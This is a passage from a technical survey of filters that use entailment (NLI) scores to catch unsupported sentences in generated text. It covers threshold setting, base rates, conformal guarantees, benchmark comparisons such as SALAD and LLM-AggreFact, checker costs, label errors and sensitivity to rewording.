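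With two labels, temperature scaling does not change how sentences rank by entailment score. A threshold of 0.70 after scaling accepts the same sentences as an original threshold of 0.985. Scaling cannot make the model better at separating supported from unsupported text, but it lets the user set the threshold according to how serious each type of error is. With three labels, the ranking can change because the scores for the other two labels affect the entailment score differently at different temperatures.

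Good calibration does not guarantee a useful filter. In *HalluScan*, the best-calibrated of six methods, with a calibration error of 0.083, was worse than the NLI model at separating sound from unsound text.

### The base rate

Temperature scaling leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it cannot correct for a base rate that differs from the one in the labeled examples. The base rate also determines whether a given threshold is worth using. Suppose a filter accepts 80% of supported sentences and rejects 85% of unsupported ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 sentences:

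| | 90% supported | 50% supported |
|---|---|---|
| Supported sentences accepted | 720 of 900 | 400 of 500 |
| Unsupported sentences accepted | 15 of 100 | 75 of 500 |
| Supported share of accepted text | 98% | 84% |
| Supported share of dropped text | 68% | 19% |

When 90% of the sentences are supported, the accepted text looks excellent, but about two thirds of the sentences the filter drops are supported. It removes 85 unsupported sentences and 180 supported ones, so it is better than no filter only if a false accept is more than about 2.1 times as harmful as a false reject. When half of the sentences are supported, the filter removes 425 unsupported sentences and 100 supported ones, which is worthwhile even if a false accept is only a quarter as harmful as a false reject.

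The filter would need to be much stricter with the second text to produce equally reliable output. If it still accepted 400 supported sentences, it could accept only 8 of the 500 unsupported ones, instead of 75, for 98% of the accepted sentences to be supported.

If the base rate is known, it can be included in the cost rule. Suppose the scores are calibrated for a balanced mix, like the DocNLI training data, and the new text has a share π of supported sentences. The filter should accept a sentence with score s when

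s / (1 − s) > (a / b) × (1 − π) / π

This gives the following thresholds:

| Supported share of the text | Equal costs | False accept nine times as costly |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.88 | 0.985 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.50 |

These values show how the same model can need a threshold of 0.985 on the DocNLI test set and 0.50 on a good summarizer's output, even if the user's tolerance for each type of error stays the same. The formula assumes that supported sentences get the same range of scores in the new text as in the balanced mix, and that unsupported sentences do too. This may be wrong if the errors in the new text are harder to detect, so the table is only a starting point.

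The share of sentences that pass gives a rough estimate of the base rate. If the filter in the example accepts 73.5% of a new text, the estimate is (0.735 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15), or 90%. Its accuracy depends on how accurate the two error rates are.

### One threshold or several

A separate threshold for each kind of text usually gives better results but requires labels for each kind. In their tests on Laban and colleagues' benchmark, Schuster and colleagues followed Laban and colleagues in tuning a threshold on the validation part of each of the six datasets. The balanced accuracies from these tests therefore apply to users who have labeled examples of the text they want to check. The advantage of separate thresholds may not be large, since Schuster and colleagues found in early trials that simple thresholds were competitive.

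A tuned threshold may fit one dataset too closely. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of how researchers test checkers, concludes that more training and tuning on labeled data often improves a checker's accuracy on similar text but makes it transfer less well to other models, subjects and definitions of an error. It recommends that comparisons report how the threshold was set and the rule for combining scores. Without this information, readers can't tell whether one checker did better only because its threshold was better tuned.

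Park and Zubiaga kept their threshold at 0.70 while changing how many turns of the conversation the model read, and accepting only high-scoring rewrites still helped. But this was a small change within one dataset, and they warn that other material may need new thresholds.

FACTOR uses different thresholds for different types of error. Muhlgay and colleagues knew which threshold to apply because they had asked the language model for a particular type of error. Most filters cannot do the same, because the type of error, such as a wrong pronoun or a wrong date, is not known in advance. But a filter can use one threshold for news summaries and another for contracts.

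A reasonable policy is to start with one threshold for all text and add a separate one for a particular kind of text only when it has enough labeled unsupported sentences. The number of unsupported sentences matters more than the total. A sample of 200 sentences that is 95% supported contains only 10 unsupported ones, so any estimate of how many the filter catches will be very rough.

### A middle band for review

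A filter can also use two thresholds and send the sentences between them to a person or a slower checker. If a review costs c and always gives the right answer, it is the cheapest choice when

c / b < p < 1 − c / a

Suppose a false accept has a loss of 10, a false reject 2 and a review 1. The filter should reject sentences whose probability of being consistent is below 0.5, accept those above 0.9 and send the rest for review. Without review, the single threshold would be 10/12, or 0.83. If the loss from a review were more than 1.67, review would never be worthwhile, because the expected loss from deciding without it is at most 1.67.

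With T = 4.96, a band from 0.5 to 0.9 in calibrated scores corresponds to 0.5 to 0.99998 in uncalibrated scores. Rounding the uncalibrated scores to two or three decimals would lose the upper boundary, so it is better to store the logits. A user can also set the band by review capacity instead of probability, for example by reviewing the 10% of sentences whose scores are closest to the threshold. Reviewers make mistakes and disagree, so review is somewhat less valuable than the formula suggests.

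### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses labeled examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate, and it does not require calibrated scores. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, apply it to text by splitting each response into claims and removing the least certain ones. With entailment scores, the procedure would be:

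1. Collect n responses and have people label every claim as supported or unsupported.
2. For each response, record the highest score of any unsupported claim, or 0 if there is none. Every claim above this value is supported.
3. Sort the n values from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the failure rate the user will tolerate.
4. In new responses, keep only the claims that score above this value.

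For example, suppose nine responses give the values 0, 0, 0.08, 0.21, 0.35, 0.52, 0.70, 0.91 and 0.98. For a failure rate of 20%, the threshold is the value at position 10 × 0.8 = 8, which is 0.91. For 10%, it is the ninth value, 0.98.

The guarantee works because a new response's value is equally likely to fall at any of the ten positions among the values of the nine labeled responses. It has at least an 80% chance of being no higher than the eighth-lowest, in which case the threshold removes all of the response's unsupported claims. A stricter guarantee needs more labeled responses, with at least 19 for a 5% failure rate and at least 99 for 1%.

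Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers, using GPT-4's own scores and checking whether the answers were correct rather than whether a given source supported them. The method raised the share of fully correct outputs from 30% to 80% for biographies and from 75% to 95% for mathematics problems, while keeping most of the claims.

*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) stresses that the guarantee applies to whole responses, not to the share of correct claims. With a target of 90%, about one response in ten may contain one or more errors. An empty response also counts as correct, so a filter with poor scores can meet the target by deleting nearly everything. Users should always check how much text remains.

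The guarantee is also an average over all responses. A filter could be right 98% of the time on short news summaries and 60% of the time on contracts and still meet an overall target of 90% if contracts are rare enough.

The methods in Mohri and Hashimoto and in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) require the labeled and new examples to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. In practice, the new responses must come from the same mix of questions, sources and models as the labeled ones. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) lists changes that can break this assumption, such as differently worded questions, a new language model or a new program for splitting claims. A user who switches to another summarizer therefore needs new labels, even if the NLI model stays the same.

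The labels used to set the threshold must also be correct. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) allows an NLI model to label claims as supported or unsupported. This reduces human work, but the guarantee then means only that this NLI model would accept the remaining claims. If the filter uses the same model, the procedure cannot reveal that model's mistakes.

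A simpler version suits filters that accept or reject single sentences. *The Semantic Illusion* (2025) sets the threshold from unsupported examples alone, using about 600 per dataset. To do this with entailment scores and an allowed failure rate of α, a user would sort the scores of n unsupported sentences from lowest to highest and set the threshold at the score in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. With 99 sentences and a failure rate of 5%, the threshold is the 95th score, and a new unsupported sentence has at most a 5% chance of scoring higher. *The Semantic Illusion* uses scores that run in the opposite direction and rounds up where its guarantee requires rounding down, but with 600 examples this changes the failure rate by less than 0.2 percentage points.

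This limit on false accepts holds at any base rate, as long as the new errors resemble the labeled ones, but it does not limit false rejects. If the NLI model scores 5% of unsupported sentences above 0.999, the threshold must be at least 0.999, and the filter may also remove most of the supported text.

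## How often the filter agrees with human readers

The most direct test of the DocNLI model against human judgment uses SALAD, a dataset that Chen and colleagues collected. It contains answers to 100 questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The answers came from WebGPT, GPT-3.5 and Alpaca, a small open model with 7 billion parameters. WebGPT always had documents to work from, while the other two generated some answers with documents and some without, which gave six sets of answers.

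Ten crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test read the answers next to three or four web extracts of about 100 words each. Three workers labeled each sentence as supported, partially supported or not supported, and marked the evidence for it. The majority label became the final one. All three agreed on 70% of the sentences and two of the three on about 26%. Chen and colleagues discarded the other 3.4%. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance, was 0.71. The researchers then merged "partially supported" with "not supported" and tested automatic checkers on the 3,857 labeled sentences.

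The table shows the percentage of correct labels. The "majority label" column shows the accuracy of giving every sentence in a set the label that is more common in that set. The human column shows how often one worker agreed with another.

| Answers | Sentences | Majority label | DocNLI model | T5-11B | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 649 | 94.9 | 91.2 | 91.2 | 93.1 |
| GPT-3.5, WebGPT's documents | 659 | 84.8 | 83.6 | 81.3 | 90.5 |
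| GPT-3.5, documents found by people | 661 | 73.4 | 76.9 | 78.8 | 88.2 |
| Alpaca, WebGPT's documents | 545 | 61.1 | 74.3 | 84.6 | 87.6 |
| GPT-3.5, no documents | 896 | 78.1 | 63.4 | 77.5 | 86.4 |
| Alpaca, no documents | 447 | 77.4 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 85.9 |
| Average | | 78.3 | 76.2 | 82.6 | 88.6 |

The gap between the models and people is probably wider than it appears from the averages. The models are scored against the majority of three workers, and a single worker would agree with that majority more often than with one other worker. Chen and colleagues also chose each model's threshold on these same sentences.

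The published average F1 scores are 0.0 for always predicting the majority label, 47.0 for the DocNLI model, 60.1 for T5-11B and 71.2 for people. These averages are hard to compare because the models' scores are for "supported" on some sets and "unsupported" on others, while the human scores are apparently all for "unsupported". On GPT-3.5's answers without documents, two workers agreed 86.4% of the time and about 22% of the sentences were supported. That would give an F1 of about 69 for "supported", but the published figure is 89.2, which fits only "unsupported". On the four sets where the models are also scored on "unsupported", the DocNLI model averages 49.4 and T5-11B 58.7.

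The documents behind each answer average between 309 and 388 words, so most roughly fit in the DocNLI model's window. SALAD therefore provides little evidence about long sources.

### Less accurate than a constant label, but still useful

The DocNLI model's average accuracy is 2.1 points below that of the majority label. This does not make it worthless, because a filter that accepts everything leaves the text as it was. The published F1 and accuracy for GPT-3.5's answers from WebGPT's documents imply these counts:

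| | DocNLI model accepts | DocNLI model rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 497 | 62 | 559 |
| Unsupported | 46 | 54 | 100 |

The filter makes 108 errors, compared with 100 if every sentence were accepted, but it lowers the unsupported share of the text from 15.2% to 8.5%. It removes 54 unsupported sentences and 62 supported ones, so it is better than no filter if a false accept is at least 1.15 times as harmful as a false reject.

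The same calculation for all four sets of answers written from documents gives a clearer comparison between the two models:

| | DocNLI model | T5-11B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported sentences caught (of 521) | 52% | 72% |
| Supported sentences lost (of 1,993) | 11% | 13% |
| Unsupported share of the text, 20.7% before filtering | 12.2% | 7.9% |

T5-11B is about 30 times larger than the DocNLI model. It catches many more errors and loses only slightly more good text.

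The DocNLI model is of little use on the answers written without documents. It accepts a third of the unsupported sentences and rejects 43% of the supported ones, so filtering raises the share of supported sentences only from 22% to 33%. These two sets of answers also account for most of the model's shortfall against a rule that always chooses the majority label. That rule does well on them by rejecting every sentence, which leaves no text.

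A checker can also estimate what share of a system's sentences its sources support. Chen and colleagues ran T5-11B on answers to all 271 questions in the test set that had supplied their 100. Given WebGPT's documents, it estimated that 91% of WebGPT's sentences were supported, 74% of GPT-3.5's and 60% of Alpaca's. The human figures for the 100 questions were 95%, 85% and 61%. T5-11B ranked the three systems correctly, but its estimate was 11 points too low for GPT-3.5 and only 1 point too low for Alpaca. *Verify with Caution* (2025) reports that other checkers' errors in estimating accuracy also vary from system to system. A user therefore cannot correct such estimates by adding a fixed number of points.

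### What the benchmarks count as an error

Several benchmarks combine collections like SALAD, but they differ in what a checker must judge. In Laban and colleagues' SummaC benchmark, the checker judges a whole news summary, which counts as inconsistent if even one detail is. TRUE, which Or Honovich and colleagues published in 2022, applies a similar yes-or-no judgment to 11 datasets that also include dialogue, paraphrases and claims written by people. The T5-11B model in the SALAD tests comes from the TRUE project.

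LLM-AggreFact, which *MiniCheck* introduced in 2024, matches a filter's task more closely because most of its claims are single sentences from language models. It began with ten datasets, and its maintainers later added RAGTruth, a set of answers and summaries written from supplied documents. The benchmark's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* defines a claim as supported if it follows logically from the documents supplied with it. LLM-AggreFact puts contradicted claims and claims that the documents don't mention in one category, and it excludes datasets with deliberately inserted errors.

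The overall score is the mean of the balanced accuracies on the eleven datasets, so WiCE, with 358 test claims, counts as much as RAGTruth, with 16,371. The share of claims that are supported ranges from 23% in REVEAL, which contains the reasoning steps of language models, to 92% in RAGTruth. SALAD is included under the name LFQA, so its sentences allow a rough comparison between the DocNLI model and much newer checkers.

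*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) is a benchmark that mostly tests whether answers are correct rather than whether a source supports them, because it counts an answer as an error if it does not match the reference answer. It compares 16 methods on 17 datasets, which include arithmetic, programming and general knowledge questions as well as summaries. Many of the methods rely on signs of uncertainty in the model that wrote the answer, such as low word probabilities or disagreement between repeated answers.

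GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, assigned the labels in OpenHalDet, so scores against those labels do not measure agreement with people. Li and colleagues found that a method's success depended on the task and on the model that wrote the answers. Access to a model's internal signals raised the best achievable score but did not reliably improve results. These findings are a reason to test any checker on the text it will filter, but they are not evidence of how well the DocNLI model works.

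### How AlignScore and MiniCheck improved on earlier models

AlignScore, from 2023, has the same RoBERTa-large base as the DocNLI model. Its developers trained it on 4.7 million examples from language tasks such as NLI, question answering and paraphrase detection, all recast as judging whether one text agrees with another. It was the strongest specialized checker when *MiniCheck* appeared in 2024.

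MiniCheck uses far less data, which language models generated to contain difficult cases. One of its two methods starts with a claim and builds documents around it:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a claim written by a person into single facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For "The library closed in March", these could be "The library closed on the day the roof repairs began" and "The roof repairs began on 3 March."
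3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all of these sentences in its own words. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another version without one of the sentences. If a separate check confirms that the fact no longer follows, the claim and the new document become an unsupported pair.

The other method starts with a real document. GPT-4 summarizes each third of it in one sentence. A program then deletes that third's sentences one at a time, and after each deletion GPT-4 checks whether the facts in the summary still follow. The program also pairs each summary sentence with the other two thirds of the document, which may support some of the same facts less directly.

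In both methods, as in DocNLI, the same claim occurs under both labels, so a model has to use the document. The differences are subtler than in DocNLI because a single missing sentence in the source can change the label.

The choice of training data made a large difference. A 770-million-parameter T5 model scored 61.4% on the original ten LLM-AggreFact datasets when trained on all 163,000 ANLI examples, but 74.7% when trained instead on 14,000 generated examples and 21,000 of the harder ANLI ones. AlignScore rose from 70.4% to 72.7% after further training on the 14,000 generated examples alone. The generated documents average fewer than 200 words, so this training does not prepare a model for long sources.

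### The current standing

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) lists the top of the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard as of 15 November 2026, where five systems score between 78.5% and 79.5%. All five are "decision models", which choose one of a fixed set of answers and give a probability for it without writing any text. The highest, nimble-v4-max, scores 79.45% and has 27 billion parameters, about 76 times as many as the DocNLI model. The GauntletScore system combines the judgments of three commercial models and scores 79.51%. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells GauntletScore.

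The next table compares these results with older ones. The first column of scores covers the SALAD answers. The second covers the original ten datasets, without RAGTruth, so that scores from 2024 and 2026 are comparable. All scores are balanced accuracies.

| Checker | SALAD answers | Mean of ten datasets |
|---|---|---|
| DocNLI model (2021) | 73.7% | – |
| SummaC-ZS (2021) | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| T5-11B (2022), as Chen and colleagues used it | 81.4% | – |
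| AlignScore (2023) | 84.5% | 70.4% |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters (2024) | 85.2% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 (tested in 2024) | 83.1% | 75.3% |
| nimble-v4-max (2026) | 89.0% | 78.4% |
| GauntletScore (2026) | 89.3% | 78.7% |

The figures for the DocNLI model and T5-11B were calculated from their published F1 and accuracy on all of SALAD, while the others are for the half that LLM-AggreFact uses for testing. Even with this difference, the DocNLI model scores about 11 points lower than AlignScore, which is the same size, so someone choosing a small checker today has little reason to prefer the DocNLI model.

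A checker's results can depend as much on how it is run as on which model is used. *MiniCheck* also tested a T5-11B from the TRUE project, apparently the same model, and reports 61.8% on the SALAD answers, about 20 points below the figure in the table. *MiniCheck* used a threshold of 0.5, while Chen and colleagues scored one document sentence at a time with a far lower threshold.

Differences at the top of the leaderboard are too small to mean much. The 95% confidence interval for GauntletScore runs from 78.47% to 80.53%, which includes the published scores of all five other systems. GauntletScore's narrow lead also depends on one dataset, AggreFact-CNN, a set of news summaries with only 57 unsupported claims. GauntletScore caught 33 of them, while one of its three component models caught 21 on its own. Without this dataset, nimble-v4-max would lead by 80.6% to 79.8%.

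Systems with similar scores can make different errors. Averaged over the eleven datasets, GauntletScore keeps 82% of supported claims and catches 77% of unsupported ones, while the component model just mentioned keeps 89% and catches 67%. In a text where 80% of claims are supported, 6.5% of the claims GauntletScore keeps would be unsupported, compared with 8.5% for the single model. But the single model would discard only 11% of the supported claims, compared with 18% for GauntletScore.

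Progress since 2024 has been slow. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck led the leaderboard that year, and Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* gives its score as 77.4%. The best score two years later is only about 2 points higher, although language models have improved a lot in that time. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, GPT-4 scored 59.2% in 2024 and nimble-v4-max scored 60.4% in 2026, not far above guessing. Errors in the labels are one likely reason.

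### Language models as judges

A general language model can do the same job when prompted to judge whether a document supports a claim. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, a leading model of autumn 2026, against Jev, one of the five decision models at the top of the leaderboard. Both judged the same 495 claims, 45 from each LLM-AggreFact dataset.

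| | Jev | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, mean of the datasets | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| Unsupported claims accepted | 23.2% | 14.1% |
| Supported claims rejected | 18% | 27% |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $0.048 | $8.93 |

GPT-6 Astra is a stricter judge than Jev, but not measurably more accurate. Its balanced accuracy could be anywhere from 5.6 points higher than Jev's to 4.5 points lower. The evidence that it accepts fewer unsupported claims is much stronger. That strictness might be worth 187 times the price for a patient leaflet, but probably not for a summary that an editor will read anyway.

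The prompt told GPT-6 Astra to answer in one word without reasoning, which may have lowered its score. A higher setting for hidden reasoning raised the score only to 74.1% and the cost to $10.70, but the prompt still discouraged reasoning. In Hobbs and Hinson's tests, an unnamed general model that read each claim once scored 79.6% on a sample of 2,992 claims, matching the best specialized systems. The two tests used different claims and prompts, so comparing their scores does not show which model is the better judge.

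Adding nine worked examples to the prompt improved 11 of the 12 language models tested in *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025). The best was o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, with a macro F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for the two labels) of 88.7. The 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck scored 81.2.

Most of that gap came from claims that require several steps of reasoning. o1 led only 85.4 to 82.0 on the LLM-AggreFact part of the test, but 75.1 to 59.3 on CoverBench, where the evidence includes tables and structured data. Seo and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter model, ClearCheck, on ANLI and 25,200 generated claims that combine facts from several documents. It scored 83.8, versus 81.1 for the same model trained on ANLI alone.

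### What a check costs

*MiniCheck* gives the cost of checking about 13,000 test claims in 2024, based on $0.80 per hour for a graphics processor or on the prices of commercial models. Per 1,000 claims, this comes to:

| Checker | Cost per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|
| AlignScore | $0.015 |
| MiniCheck, 770 million parameters | $0.018 |
| SummaC-ZS | $0.065 |
| T5-11B | $0.57 |
| GPT-4 | $8.20 |

The DocNLI model is the same size as AlignScore, so a pass should cost about the same, a small fraction of a cent. Jev costs about three times as much as AlignScore did, but users don't need their own hardware. A leading language model still costs roughly what GPT-4 did in 2024.

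According to *MiniCheck*, checking a biography of 110 to 150 words fact by fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 checks. At the prices in the table, 200 checks would cost about $1.64 with GPT-4 and less than half a cent with the small MiniCheck model.

Money can be saved by using a cheaper model, Jev, and sending only its uncertain cases to GPT-6 Astra. This combination had a balanced accuracy of 74.1% at $2.92 per 1,000 claims. But Do Rosario and Atef got equally good results by sending the same share of claims at random, so Jev's confidence did not measurably help identify the claims it would get wrong. The combination also accepted 19.2% of unsupported claims, more than GPT-6 Astra alone.

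### Errors in the labels

All these scores are measured against human labels, some of which are wrong. Chen and colleagues rechecked 107 SALAD sentences that crowdworkers had labeled as not supported and found that about 14% were at least partly supported. A checker that accepts one of these mislabeled sentences may be right but still be marked wrong. Chen and colleagues did not recheck supported sentences in the same way, so the error rate for the whole dataset is unknown.

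Seo and colleagues audited 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including all eleven in LLM-AggreFact. Reading every example would have taken too long, so they had four language models judge the claims and explain their verdicts. They kept an example for review if a model disagreed with the human label and three further checks found no fault in its explanation. This left 344 examples, and two people reviewed each one:

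| Finding | Examples | Share of all 1,749 |
|---|---|---|
| The original label was wrong | 117 | 6.7% |
| The case was ambiguous | 159 | 9.1% |
| The language model was wrong | 68 | 3.9% |

The language models were clearly wrong in only a fifth of the disputed cases. Many ambiguous cases depend on how much a reader may assume. In one, the answer depends on whether the reader knows that the "Red Devils" are the football club Manchester United. In others, it is unclear whether "1,000" is an acceptable rounding of "1000.3".

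Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous cases changed the ranking of the checkers. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth among nine systems, although its macro F1 rose from 73.4 to 81.2. The score of o1, prompted without examples, rose from 72.7 to 85.4.

The method favors language models to some extent. It reviews a label only if a language model's answer differs from it, so it cannot find mistakes that the models share with the annotators. The ranking excluded the four models used to select the examples, but other language models may give similar answers. Seo and colleagues also warn against applying the combined 16% to the full datasets, because they had already filtered out nearly half of the original examples and balanced the labels.

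The audit found far more problems in some datasets than in others. The number of unsupported claims fell from 47 to 21 in the AggreFact-CNN sample and from 50 to 29 in the ExpertQA sample. In the SALAD sample it fell only from 50 to 41, mostly because of ambiguous cases. GauntletScore's narrow lead is on AggreFact-CNN, and it means even less if many of the 57 test claims labeled unsupported there are in fact supported.

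*DeepFact* manually reviews 36 cases in which its checker disagreed with benchmark labels and attributes 32 to doubtful labels or unclear claims. *ThinknCheck* (2026), which presents a 1-billion-parameter checker, reports that GPT-4o-mini disagreed with about 21% of the labels in LLM-AggreFact's development set. That figure includes GPT-4o-mini's own mistakes, so it is not an estimate of label errors. The disagreement is also a reason for caution about OpenHalDet, which GPT-4o-mini labeled. *ThinknCheck* leaves every disputed example out of its training data, which removes bad labels but probably also many of the hardest claims.

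### Accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text

A good average on LLM-AggreFact does not guarantee good results on specialized text. In *FISCAL* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck correctly labeled 71.7% of claims about financial documents. Further training on similar claims raised this to 86.7%. The same training raised accuracy less on two other financial datasets, from 69.2% to 75.6% and from 58.6% to 62.6%, so part of the first gain came from learning the style of one dataset.

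Peer reviews are harder still to check. *PremiseCheck* (2026) uses checkers to find factual mistakes in reviewers' comments on scientific papers. The same MiniCheck had a ROC-AUC of 59.5% when it compared whole comments with the paper, compared with 50% for guessing. Reviewers often criticize a paper for something it lacks, such as a comparison with an earlier method. A checker that looks for a supporting passage may find none, even when the criticism is correct.

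## Errors on long sources and on reworded text

Scores can be too low for supported sentences that share few words with the source or whose evidence is scattered, and too high for unsupported sentences that repeat the source's words. For example, the library notice supports "Young readers are gathering in another building", although none of the sentence's six pairs of adjacent words appear in the notice. Four of the five pairs in "The library closed on 3 April" do appear there, but the sentence is wrong.

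Researchers have studied these errors mostly with checkers other than the DocNLI model. Of these, AlignScore is the most similar to the DocNLI model and has the same RoBERTa base.

### Seven ways to reword a summary

Mujahid and colleagues began with texts that they took to be sound, had GPT-4o reword them, and measured how far the scores of six checkers moved. The texts came from three collections:

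- **SQuALITY** has expert-written summaries of science fiction stories. The test used 260 summaries, and the stories average about 6,100 tokens.
- **LexAbSumm** has summaries of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights. The test used 351 summaries, and the judgments average about 10,800 tokens.
- **ScholarQABench** has long answers to questions about computer science, each based on several papers. The test used 100 answers, with about 14,700 tokens of source text for each.

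GPT-4o made seven versions of every text. Two of the edits went beyond ordinary rewording. One added negations that were supposed to be logically equivalent to the original, and the other inserted an unrelated sentence from the source.

The checkers were AlignScore, the two SummaC methods, the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck, BARTScore and UniEval, a T5 model that answers yes-or-no questions about a text's quality. A summary's score is the mean of its sentence scores. These are the averages for the legal summaries:

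| Version | AlignScore | SummaC-ZS | SummaC-Conv | MiniCheck | UniEval | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
| Synonyms | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Smaller vocabulary | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Simpler sentences | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Paraphrase | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
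| Shortened | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Added source sentence | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Negations | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.07 |

Paraphrasing legal summaries lowered AlignScore's average from 0.52 to 0.38, and shortening them lowered it to 0.42. With a threshold of 0.5, a summary with the average score would pass in its original wording and fail after either edit. SummaC-Conv lost about a third of its score on paraphrases, while SummaC-ZS did not drop. BARTScore fell by more than half when GPT-4o substituted synonyms, as expected of a measure of how likely the exact words are.

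Simplifying the sentences raised the scores of AlignScore and both SummaC methods. Long legal sentences contain several claims, so shorter ones give the checker less to match. Adding a sentence copied from the source also raised most scores, because a copied sentence is easy to support and raises the mean. The higher mean does not affect a filter that accepts or rejects each sentence separately.

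Rewording had smaller effects on the other two collections. The largest was a drop in AlignScore from 0.18 to 0.11 on shortened story summaries. Most scores on these texts were already too low to fall much further. Increases and decreases can also cancel out in an average, so Mujahid and colleagues calculated the average size of the changes regardless of direction. This was again largest on legal text, where AlignScore changed the most.

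### The negated summaries

MiniCheck and UniEval scores hardly changed with the other edits, but their scores on legal text fell by half when GPT-4o added negations. Mujahid and colleagues conclude that these checkers have trouble with logically equivalent negations, but the edited texts do not support this well because many are not equivalent to the originals. In the one negated example they print, GPT-4o changed a statement that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluid dynamics to say that they "do not learn from observations of fluid dynamics".

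Mujahid and colleagues' own check supports this conclusion. An NLI model compared every edited sentence with the original summary and found a contradiction in 54% to 68% of the negated sentences, depending on the collection, but in at most about 5% of sentences with other edits. Mujahid and colleagues reply that a negation can look contradictory in one sentence while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. This may be true of some summaries, but the rest of the printed example does not restore the lost claims.

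A good checker should lower a summary's score when an edit makes it contradict its source. The drop in MiniCheck's scores may therefore be mostly correct, and stable scores may mean that a checker missed the contradiction. AlignScore gave the negated story summaries an average of 0.20, slightly more than the 0.18 it gave the originals.

The check on the other six edits is reassuring, but it counted only contradictions, so it would have missed a paraphrase that added an unsupported detail. Still, MiniCheck and UniEval scored the legal paraphrases at least as high as the originals, so new errors are unlikely to explain AlignScore's drop.

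### How much of the source the checker reads

In a second test, Mujahid and colleagues changed the length of the passages that the checkers read. For each summary sentence, they retrieved the most similar source sentences and added zero, one or two neighboring sentences on each side. The table shows the average scores of the original texts with no neighbors and with two on each side:

| Checker | Legal judgments | Stories | Science papers |
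|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 0.36 → 0.64 | 0.10 → 0.24 | 0.15 → 0.27 |
| MiniCheck | 0.47 → 0.60 | 0.11 → 0.19 | 0.17 → 0.15 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.11 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.20 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 → 0.34 | 0.22 → 0.24 | 0.22 → 0.25 |
| UniEval | 0.81 → 0.84 | 0.67 → 0.70 | 0.72 → 0.74 |
| BARTScore | 0.15 → 0.16 | 0.03 → 0.03 | 0.03 → 0.02 |

AlignScore gained the most from longer passages, especially on legal text, where an argument often runs over several sentences. The SummaC methods gained little, probably because they compare a claim with one source sentence at a time. A longer passage adds more sentences to compare, but each comparison still uses only one.

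MiniCheck's scores on the stories average 0.19, so at most 38% of the sentences can score above 0.5, even if all the others score zero. (This counts every summary equally, whatever its length.) A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore reject at least 62% of the sentences in summaries that experts wrote after reading the stories, which is more than are likely to contain mistakes.

Much of this problem seems to come from the short passages. Mujahid and colleagues write that they used MiniCheck's 32,000-token window to give it the full document, which cannot be true of the test with different passage lengths. It does seem to be true of the rewording test. There, the other five checkers have the same scores for the original texts as they do with one neighbor on each side, but MiniCheck's are much higher:

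| Text | MiniCheck, passages with one neighbor on each side | MiniCheck, rewording test |
|---|---|---|
| Legal judgments | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Stories | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Science papers | 0.15 | 0.32 |

If this reading is right, the rewording test did not compare the checkers on equal terms. MiniCheck may have been stable partly because it received the whole document, while AlignScore had only a few sentences to match with each paraphrase.

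A higher average score on these texts does not mean a checker is more accurate. The texts have no human labels and are all supposed to be sound, so a program that gave every sentence a score of 1 would look perfect. A fair test must also include unsupported claims.

*Verify with Caution* tested the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on human-labeled claims from LLM-AggreFact about documents of more than 500 words. The model judged the claims first with the full document and then with chunks of about 500 tokens. With the full document, it accepted more of the supported claims but also more of the unsupported ones. Longer passages can thus reduce false rejects but increase false accepts, and part of AlignScore's rise from 0.36 to 0.64 might also have come with more false accepts.

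Bishop and colleagues found that including neighboring sentences made little difference to agreement with people, even with two on each side, where Kendall's tau was 0.595. But they tested only BARTScore, whose averages also hardly changed with passage length in the stress test. Whether longer passages make AlignScore agree better with people remains untested.

### Evidence spread over the source

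Some claims are supported only by several passages taken together. In a judgment about a conscientious objector, one sentence may be enough to support the claim "Two civilian members of the board were absent", while it may take a dozen to support "The procedure lacked basic safeguards".

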